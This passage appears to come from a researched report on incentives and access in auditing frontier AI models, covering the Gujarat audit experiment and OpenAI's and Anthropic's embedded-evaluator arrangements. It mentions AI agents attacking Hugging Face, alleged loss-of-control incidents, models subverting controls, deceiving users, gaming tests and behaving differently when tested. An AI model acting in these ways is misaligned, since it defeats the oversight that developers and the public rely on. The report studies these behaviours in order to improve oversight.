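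For the same reason, bias is likely to be worst near the pass mark. A false pass is easy to expose when the evidence is clear, but when it is ambiguous, an honest expert might have passed the client too, so *p* is close to zero. The auditor may not notice the bias. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

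In the earlier example, a model broke into a test network once and came close three more times. An auditor hoping for another contract could present the near misses as reassuring without writing anything false. The auditor could also have given the model fewer attempts.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors visit a plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

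The rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed a certificate, could take on at most 15 plants a year, and could lose the certificate for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

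The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
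- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. These did not affect the auditors' pay, but they made it possible to compare how honestly auditors reported in the two groups.

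#### What the auditors reported

The results for suspended particles, an air pollutant, are the most striking. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks.

The false passes therefore went well beyond borderline cases. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the backchecks found, which is odd if they only wanted to please the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than properly measuring a very clean plant. So the old system seems to have encouraged auditors to skip work as well as to be lenient.

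Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. That figure understates how often they missed a violation, because it is a share of all readings, including those from plants that met the limit. Like the disparity rate for hospitals, it equals *f* × *m*, where *f* is the share of failures and *m* is the miss rate. In the backchecks, *f* was 44%, so the implied miss rate was about 65%.

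| | Plant hires and pays | Reformed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit in backchecks (*f*) | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant (*f* × *m*) | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Implied miss rate (*m*) | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a "compliant" reading was really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

The last two rows are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates, assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, both miss rates were higher. The reform cut false passes by about 80%, and a pass became much better evidence of compliance.

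Some of the gap under the old system could be genuine, but this probably explains little of the 29%. Auditors arranged their visits in advance and the backcheckers did not, so a plant could have cleaned up for the auditor and then stopped. But plants under the reformed terms had at least as much reason to do this, and their gap was only 5 percentage points.

#### The same auditors under both systems

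Better audit firms joining the reform can't explain its result. Duflo and colleagues could check this because some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the reformed terms, compared with a difference of 15 points across all firms.

This comparison has limits. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports directly with the backchecks, the estimate was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. And because the comparison is between firms rather than individuals, a firm could have sent its more careful team to the reformed plants, though that would still have been a response to the terms of the work.

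Anyone choosing between METR, Accenture and a government institute should consider the terms each works under as well as its record, because an auditor that did well under one set of terms may not do so under another.

#### Which of the four changes mattered

Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received all the changes. The sample was too small to test each one separately.

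Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. In the notation above, assigning the auditor and paying it centrally brings *q* close to zero, because the plant can't dismiss the auditor. Backchecks raise *p*. A better fee raises *L*, since the auditor has more to lose if the regulator excludes it. But if only the fee rose, the auditor could keep the extra money without doing a better audit. With backchecks alone, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and an assigned auditor whose fee was too low could not afford to take the measurements.

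There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Auditors who had recently faced a backcheck also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so other changes over time could have contributed.

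#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times. An honest report therefore gave the dirtiest plants a much stronger reason to clean up than it gave the others. More accurate AI audits would probably also change developers' behaviour most where a bad result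 has serious consequences.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Duflo and colleagues (2012) reported that many of the most respected auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses to focus on consulting. They also found that auditors gave the most false passes for the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty. Similarly, an AI auditor paid by a developer would face the strongest pressure over the findings most likely to stop a release.

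### Credit ratings and factory inspections

Gujarat had an unusually bad audit market, and an auditor with an international reputation might be harder to influence. Credit rating agencies have such reputations, and the companies whose debt they rate usually pay them. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings diverged more where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

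Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences between their clients can't explain the gap. The agencies may use different methods, but it is less clear why that would make the gap grow with the money involved. This evidence is still weaker than evidence from random assignment, since companies that bring an agency more business may be harder to rate for other reasons.

Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied one agency's ratings of bundled debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that the accuracy of developers' internal checks could also depend on how close the checkers are to the product.

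Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and fewer when an auditor had visited the same factory before. The study did not assign payment at random, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have differed from the rest. But a buyer has a reason to want to know about a supplier's problems, as an investor does about a borrower's. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of the buyer would be a business customer or an insurer.

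### Developers auditing themselves

A developer that audits its own model pays for the audit and profits if the model passes. But it also bears part of the cost if the model causes harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. It therefore has some reason to want an accurate result, unlike a Gujarat plant that only needed a certificate.

That reason is stronger when the developer would bear more of the harm. As an invented example, suppose that delaying a model would cost its developer $500 million, and that releasing it carries a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $20 billion. The developer's expected loss from release is $200 million, less than the cost of delay, so its shareholders would do better if it released the model, even though the total expected loss to everyone is $1 billion. A self-audit should therefore be more reliable for faults that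 hurt the developer's own customers, such as a model that deletes their files, than for faults that mostly harm strangers.

Employees can face the same choice on a smaller scale. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a person who recommends a delay may reduce the value of their savings. The shares would also lose value after a disaster, but a disaster is only possible, while a delay is certain and immediate. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave a developer to become outside assessors often can't sell their shares for some time, so they can still have a conflict of interest in their new role. Developers could pay safety staff only in cash, but recruiting would be harder unless they paid enough extra to replace the shares.

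Staff may also worry about their jobs. CNBC (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who believe Balesni have a reason to tell evaluators less.

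#### What an internal audit team would change

Large companies in other industries have long used internal audit teams to address part of this problem. The team checks whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board, so that the managers it checks do not control what the board hears. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how an AI developer could set up such a team. A chief audit executive would propose a plan of audits, and the board would approve it.

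The difference would matter most when a deadline conflicts with a safety rule. Suppose a company's rules require a two-week test before any release, and the executive in charge of the launch wants to stop after one week. A safety researcher who works for that executive can object, but the executive may decide whether anyone more senior hears the objection. An internal auditor could compare the test log with the rule, without repeating the test, and tell the board that the company had broken the rule.

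Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls), and of the company's decision-making. They expect model audits to be the most expensive and to go out of date fastest. Audits of systems and decisions need fewer specialists in advanced AI, because ordinary security and governance auditors already have many of the skills. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence that existing outside checks covered company-wide governance or compliance with developers' own safety frameworks. Internal audit may therefore be most useful in areas where outside model testers currently do little.

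The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company decides who does the work. Gomez and colleagues consider an internal team, an outside provider and a mixture of the two. An internal team is less of a security risk because fewer outsiders see sensitive material, but its independence is easier to doubt.

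Internal auditors still work for the company they audit. Reporting to the board frees them from pressure by the executive in charge of a release, but the board may want the release just as much. The problem would be worse at a company whose founder dominates the board. Griffin and Tang's result is a reason to expect some benefit from separating internal checkers from the business, but they studied debt ratings. Gomez and colleagues set out design options for internal audit teams, but nobody appears to have measured whether such a team makes an AI developer's audits more accurate.

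### Independent auditors: access, contracts and donors

An outside auditor is not on the developer's payroll but still needs money, staff and models to test, and developers control the models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators.

In the notation above, *V* includes future access as well as fees. An evaluator that refuses payment but needs to see the next model could lose that access by writing a harsh report. In AI, *p* is also low, because nobody routinely backchecks audits and the true answer is often unknown, so even a small benefit from leniency could matter.

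#### Donors

METR takes no fees from developers and can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It lists donors such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also gets government money through a contribution from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

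Donors have recently committed much more money to METR. CNBC reported that METR announced in August 2026 about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the developers it assesses employ thousands. METR's founder, Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it competes with those developers for staff because it has to follow the latest safety research.

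A donor can withdraw support just as a client can, but a donor usually gains nothing when a particular model passes, so the pressure towards false passes should be weaker. Relying on one donor creates its own risk, however. Epoch AI is a non-profit that measures progress in AI. Its *Support us* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that had given $8.5 million the year before. These figures let readers see how much Epoch AI depends on that funder. METR names its donors but does not list how much each gives, so its dependence on any one of them is harder to check.

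#### The charge of ideological and personal ties

Some critics distrust evaluators for their beliefs more than for their funding. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a serious threat to humanity.

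Critics have also pointed to the evaluators' ties to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A spokesperson told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

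These two criticisms imply opposite errors. An evaluator convinced that AI is dangerous might read too much into weak evidence and raise more false alarms. One with friends at the company might give the company the benefit of the doubt and miss more real problems. If both criticisms were true, the errors could partly cancel out in an average, but individual verdicts would still be less reliable.

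The evidence for either bias is thin. METR published the criticism of Anthropic's risk report described earlier even though Anthropic gives it access. As for the other bias, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems aren't gaming their tasks for very long-term goals, and called this "really good news". Two examples are too few to estimate how often either group makes each kind of mistake.

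Avoiding such ties altogether would also narrow the choice of assessors. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

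#### Commercial auditors

Anthropic's first embedded assessors come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. CNBC reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its contribution, and that Anthropic cited the urgency of the work as the reason. Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

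An auditor's other business with a developer may create a larger conflict of interest than the audit fee. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture* (2025) describes an Accenture business group of about 30,000 people who would be trained to use Claude, Anthropic's model. A damaging safety report could hurt a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

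Because Accenture is large, it depends less on any single client than a small evaluator would, and a discredited audit could damage its reputation with many others. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can keep auditors more honest in markets with few firms, but they note that even in very concentrated markets in the United States, reporting has not been reliably accurate without supervision.

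A start-up has different pressures because its investors expect growth, which depends on keeping customers. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year, according to CNBC. Whether the pressure to keep customers encourages leniency depends on the customer. A bank choosing between models would want to know their weaknesses, while a developer advertising a model might prefer not to publish them.

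Freedman warned that evaluators dependent on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". He has an interest here, because Fathom promotes government-licensed verification organisations as the remedy. The Gujarat results support his concern about revenue, but they also suggest that a licence would achieve little without further checks, since Gujarat's auditors already had certificates. Written conflict-of-interest policies, such as Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), are similarly limited unless outsiders can test the organisation's work.

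#### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the largest AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies.

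This resembles the first two parts of the Gujarat reform, in which someone other than the plant chose and paid the auditor, but has no equivalent of the backchecks or the bonus for accuracy. The fund would lower *q*, because a developer could no longer dismiss an assessor who displeased it, but an assessor who did careless work would be little more likely to be caught than before. We therefore can't infer from Duflo and colleagues' results how well such a fund would work by itself.

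Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms could take the same measurements with the same equipment. Few organisations can test whether a model deceives its users or helps to make a biological weapon, and those that can may not be interchangeable. A fund could assign common tests to qualified assessors at random and choose specialists for the rest, although choosing them would give influence back to whoever controls the fund.

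### Government testers

Developers do not pay government testers' salaries, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But governments want their own countries' AI companies to succeed, and staff may later want to work for those companies. Many people have confident opinions about how these incentives affect AI audits, but there is much less evidence.

The US government, which includes CAISI, openly prefers that companies police themselves. CNBC reported that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave companies alone. A White House official told Curi that if companies considered the situation so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

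None of this shows that anyone has told CAISI to soften a finding, but a government can also influence audits by deciding how much money testers receive and which risks they examine. CAISI's successful attack on ChatGPT Agent, described earlier, is evidence that it isn't generally reluctant to find fault with American products. However, the developer had invited that test and could fix the problem. Publishing a finding that delayed a major American release would be a harder test of CAISI's independence.

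**Industry hiring.** A tester who hopes for a better-paid job at a developer may hesitate to offend it. Some people do make such moves. Christiano, for example, was a government AI safety official before he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. These moves show that the opportunity exists, but not that it changes verdicts. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for such an effect among state bank examiners. The temptation may be stronger in AI if developers outbid public salaries by more than banks do, so it is worth looking for an effect there, though the pay gap alone wouldn't be evidence of one.

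The concern that governments protect local industry is better supported, because state bank supervisors were more lenient in hard times. The American government could have a similar motive to be lenient with companies it considers important to growth and to competition with China. The British institute has less commercial reason to protect American developers, although its government may want them to invest in Britain.

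**Access.** Government testers, like non-profits, see unreleased models only by voluntary agreement, so a developer that disliked the results could presumably withhold its next model. Public funding removes the fee from *V*, but *V* still includes the value of future access until a law guarantees that access.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek can be checked directly for national bias. A poor result for a Chinese model would suit the American government whether or not it was accurate, so the result alone can't show whether CAISI was biased. But anyone can download DeepSeek, so a laboratory in a country with no stake in the competition between the US and China could run the same tests on it and on comparable downloadable American models. If the laboratory's scores were close to CAISI's for the American models but consistently better for DeepSeek, that would be evidence of bias.

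## What each auditing body may see and publish

Anyone who doubts CAISI's results for DeepSeek can download the model and repeat the tests. Outsiders can't do that with unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer decides what outsiders may examine and how much of the evidence readers will see. An auditor with too little access may miss a fault, and one with good access but no right to publish the evidence may find a fault and be unable to convince anyone else of it.

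### What each level of access can test

Every customer has the lowest level of access, which is to send requests to a finished product and read the answers. A developer can give an auditor more access by switching off the safeguards that make a model refuse requests, or by showing the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It can also provide checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) or the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Finally, it can share its training data, records and internal messages, and let the auditor question its staff.

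| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the finished product | The product refuses a given set of requests for help with a cyberattack | The model couldn't help even if someone got past the refusals |
| A version without safeguards, with raw chain of thought | The model fails to break into a test network even when nothing makes it refuse | The model behaved well earlier in training |
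| Checkpoints and weights | A little extra training doesn't bring out a hidden ability | The developer didn't train the model to pass the safety test |
| Training data, code and logs | The developer didn't train the model to pass the safety test | Staff follow up the alarms that their monitoring system raises |
| Records of internal use and monitoring | Staff followed up last month's alarms | Nobody had doubts that they left out of the records |
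| Internal messages and interviews | Managers heard about staff doubts before a release | The model has no faults that everyone at the company overlooked |

Suppose a model accepts shutdown in 98 out of 100 trials of a test that checks whether it resists being shut down. It may also accept shutdown outside the test, or the developer may have trained it on near-copies of the test. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can't tell which. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave this example and argued that only access to material such as training data and test logs would settle the question, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

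Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this isn't enough. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

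Apollo adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument for earlier access, but it doesn't show that outsiders inside OpenAI would have prevented the attack, though many researchers believe they would have. They would have had to spot the problem in time among a huge number of records. Even after the attack, METR's inquiry had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Apollo also has an interest in the question, since it does this kind of work.

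More access isn't always more useful. For example, an auditor checking whether a company followed up on last month's alarms needs to see the alarm records and talk to the people who handled them, but access to the model's weights wouldn't help.

### What the three kinds of auditing body receive

A developer can give its own testers access at every level, but readers of a system card see only what the company chooses to publish.

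Independent auditors have mostly been given access to models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had worked with early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says that the use of early checkpoints began with GPT-4 and that outside teams apply their own methods. Outside tests of GPT-5 covered deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work, among other things. Early checkpoints give testers more time before a release, but the table above shows why they reveal little about what the developer did in training.

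METR got more access when it assessed several developers in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and a wide range of private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. Because the exercise covers companies rather than particular models, METR can repeat it without waiting for a model release.

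Government testers also depend on what developers agree to show them. OpenAI's survey reply listed the US and UK institutes as outside testers, alongside three private laboratories, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the CAISI team understand how the product's parts fitted together. A tester who saw only the agent's answers would have been much less likely to find the combination of weaknesses that CAISI exploited.

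### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. ITPro quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff.

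Together these cover most of the levels in the table, but each assessor sees only what OpenAI agrees its task requires, and the terms differ. Apollo and Transluce have both described their terms in some detail. The details for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's statements as Zvi reproduces them, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Those for Transluce come mainly from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

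| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Main question | Do models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | A handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
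| Records | Relevant code and data, training runs with the model's reasoning and rewards, behaviour flagged by monitors | Selected tests, many transcripts from training and testing, documents arguing that a model is safe |
| Staff | Those OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Those OpenAI has approved |
| Requests for more | OpenAI can refuse on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable | OpenAI decides; Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
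| Publication | Two reports, with redaction of confidential information | One report, with redaction of non-public information and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet outsiders before showing them its most sensitive systems, but OpenAI could also use its veto to keep out an assessor known to be demanding. Requiring OpenAI to give written reasons for each rejection would make that harder.

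METR has an unusual degree of freedom within a narrow area. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Zvi quotes, METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, reported by Mother Jones, that the scope is less expansive than METR had proposed. In October METR had said that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

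The number of attempts METR can sample will affect what it can conclude. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 100,000. If METR examined 10,000 attempts at random, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous attempts. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it would need to examine about 300,000. METR can find suspicious attempts much faster by using monitoring records, but only if OpenAI's monitoring detected them.

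Goodfire's announcement promises "deep access" to internal models and systems, a phrase Mother Jones criticises as vague. Zvi sees the arrangement as something like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire is evidently willing to disappoint OpenAI, but OpenAI may still want to buy it, and that possibility gives OpenAI unusual influence over its assessor.

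#### How much of one model Apollo may examine

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about what their agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI took the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). A technical employee of OpenAI described that part as the complete training run of a frontier model, according to an Arabic-language report (Elbadil, *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق*, 2026).

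Both descriptions may be accurate. Developers train a model in several stages, so a complete reinforcement-learning run, for example, would still be only part of its training. The two sides would then disagree about whether that part is enough.

How much an auditor needs to see depends on the claim being assessed. Apollo set out to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring the models' reasoning could detect it. Records from one training run are good evidence about the first claim, at least for that model. They are poor evidence about the third, because a model in internal use does different work, with different tools, from a model in training. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

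Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step but said that the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. If Apollo reports that it couldn't assess a claim, readers should not treat that as a pass.

#### The gap between the pledge and the terms

Critics compared the programme with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the staff messaging system. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

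Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Zvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented it as a way of meeting the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy because it calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator.

METR's lack of access to OpenAI's Slack matters because an assessor can request a document only if it suspects the document exists. Staff messages might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to ask about, such as a monitor that an engineer says keeps failing. They also contain personal matters, legal advice and plans for unrelated products, so OpenAI has reasons not to share them all. It could instead let METR search the channels used by the team responsible for the training run.

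"Employee-like" is also a loose standard. A large company is unlikely to let every employee see its training data, so an assessor could have deeper access than most staff and still lack the freedom to ask a colleague what went wrong. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as "deep" and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment. Von Arx mainly objects that the access is narrow, and they could both be right.

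OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The lack of a settled standard may explain why the four agreements differ, but it doesn't explain why they are narrower than Altman's promise, because OpenAI could have offered more without a standard. Some standards do cover the conditions of evaluations, and Transluce will report its working conditions using one of them, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1.

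Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will make the promise of deeper access easier to judge. They have not settled the details.

### What Anthropic has done about its own pledge

Anthropic made its pledge first, but TecnoAndroid described OpenAI as apparently the first company to act on the idea. Whether OpenAI was first depends on what counts as an embedded assessment. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, already drew on internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic has also chosen Faculty, part of Accenture, for its first formally embedded assessment.

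Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly on payment. Anthropic pays Accenture, while Transluce takes no money from OpenAI and METR accepts no fees from any developer. The two companies are more alike on publication, because both can remove confidential evidence from auditors' reports. Anthropic redacted METR's report, and Apollo and Transluce have accepted that OpenAI may redact theirs.

According to NPR, METR's redacted report still raised concerns among researchers about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI by itself. But it dealt with only one question, so it is a limited test of Anthropic's promise. Faculty's work will be a better test. Readers will need to know whether its assessors could choose whom to interview, what Anthropic refused to show them, and whether they could disclose those refusals.

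### What readers get to see

OpenAI's agreements let the company remove confidential information from what is published, and they limit the use of what employees say. Its agreement with Transluce also bars publishing any results about some models.

Removing evidence weakens a report even if the conclusion stays. Suppose Apollo finds that a model hid errors from its users in 40 training tasks, and OpenAI removes the examples because they reveal how it trains models. Apollo could still publish the finding and explain how the redaction affects it. But other researchers couldn't check whether the model was deceptive or had just made mistakes. They would have to trust Apollo's reading, while OpenAI, which has the examples, could dispute it.

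Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week in August, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it has no access to those records, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

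Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If it found that one deceived its users, the public report would have to omit the finding. This is a serious gap because, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks arise during internal use. A public report from Transluce that finds no problems will therefore be evidence only about released models.

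Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee could act on a finding that the public never sees, so the audit may still make a model safer. But outsiders must then trust the committee as well as the assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, which would normally give a company time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it.

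OpenAI may also have legal reasons for caution. ITPro reports that California sued the company in the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A detailed finding by an embedded assessor could become evidence in a case like that.

#### What a refusal tells readers

Apollo and Transluce have both secured the right to describe the limits of their work, a practice Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This helps readers, but how much depends on how often developers refuse access for good reasons.

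Suppose a developer receives 100 requests for sensitive records, 20 of which would reveal a serious fault. It refuses 16 of those 20, and it also refuses 32 of the other 80 to protect real trade secrets. A third of the 48 refused requests would have revealed a fault, compared with 8% of the granted ones. A refusal should therefore worry readers, even though most refusals in this example protect real trade secrets.

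Now suppose that assessors can read the records in a secure room, so only 8 of the 80 harmless requests give the developer a good reason to refuse. If it refuses those 8 and the same 16 damaging requests as before, 16 of its 24 refusals, or two thirds, conceal a fault. Secure rooms therefore give assessors more to read and make each remaining refusal stronger evidence of a fault.

### Staff who are afraid to talk

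Employees can tell assessors where to look. Von Arx said that they help outsiders find their blind spots. An engineer might know about problems that an assessor could miss even after weeks with the logs, such as a test run with the wrong settings or a colleague's warning that never reached the people deciding on a release.

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 matters for audits. OpenAI cites breaches of its policies on sensitive information, while Balesni and Korbak attribute the dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because the evidence probably includes the information OpenAI says it was protecting.

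Whichever account is right, staff have reason to be more cautious and even afraid to speak. If OpenAI's is correct, an employee may still be unsure where a helpful answer ends and a violation begins, and if Balesni and Korbak's is correct, even a reasonable conversation could get someone fired. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but this is the account of one person in a dispute with the company.

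The effect on an audit could be large. Suppose assessors have a 40% chance of finding a serious fault through their own tests and, independently, a 50% chance of hearing about it from an employee. They miss the fault only if neither happens, so the miss rate is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If fear reduces the chance of a tip to 10%, the miss rate rises to 54%. With the failure and false-alarm rates used earlier (20% and 5%), the chance that a passed system fails the standard rises from about 7% to 12%.

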